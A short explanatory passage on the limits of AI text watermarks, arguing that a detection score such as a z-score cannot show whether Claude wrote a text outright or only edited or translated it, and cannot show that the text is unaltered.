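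Saying that the model *wrote* the text is a much stronger claim. Anthropic states that its mark can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gives the example of a press release that people drafted and Claude only cleaned up or translated. The strength of the score doesn't show how much the model wrote. A 400-token text scores z = 4 if the model wrote all of it and 60% of its tokens are green. It also scores 4 if the model wrote half, with 70% green, and a person wrote the rest. Monash Lens' *It’s not cheating, it’s quiet efficiency* similarly says that texts Claude only helped phrase carry the same mark as a list of productivity tips that it produced entirely.

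A positive result is almost no evidence that the text is unaltered, because providers want their marks to survive editing. To check a disputed sentence, someone would need the original answer or a valid signature. Claude's mark doesn't identify the chat it came from, so even Anthropic would have to search for the original answer by its wording, if it had kept a copy.
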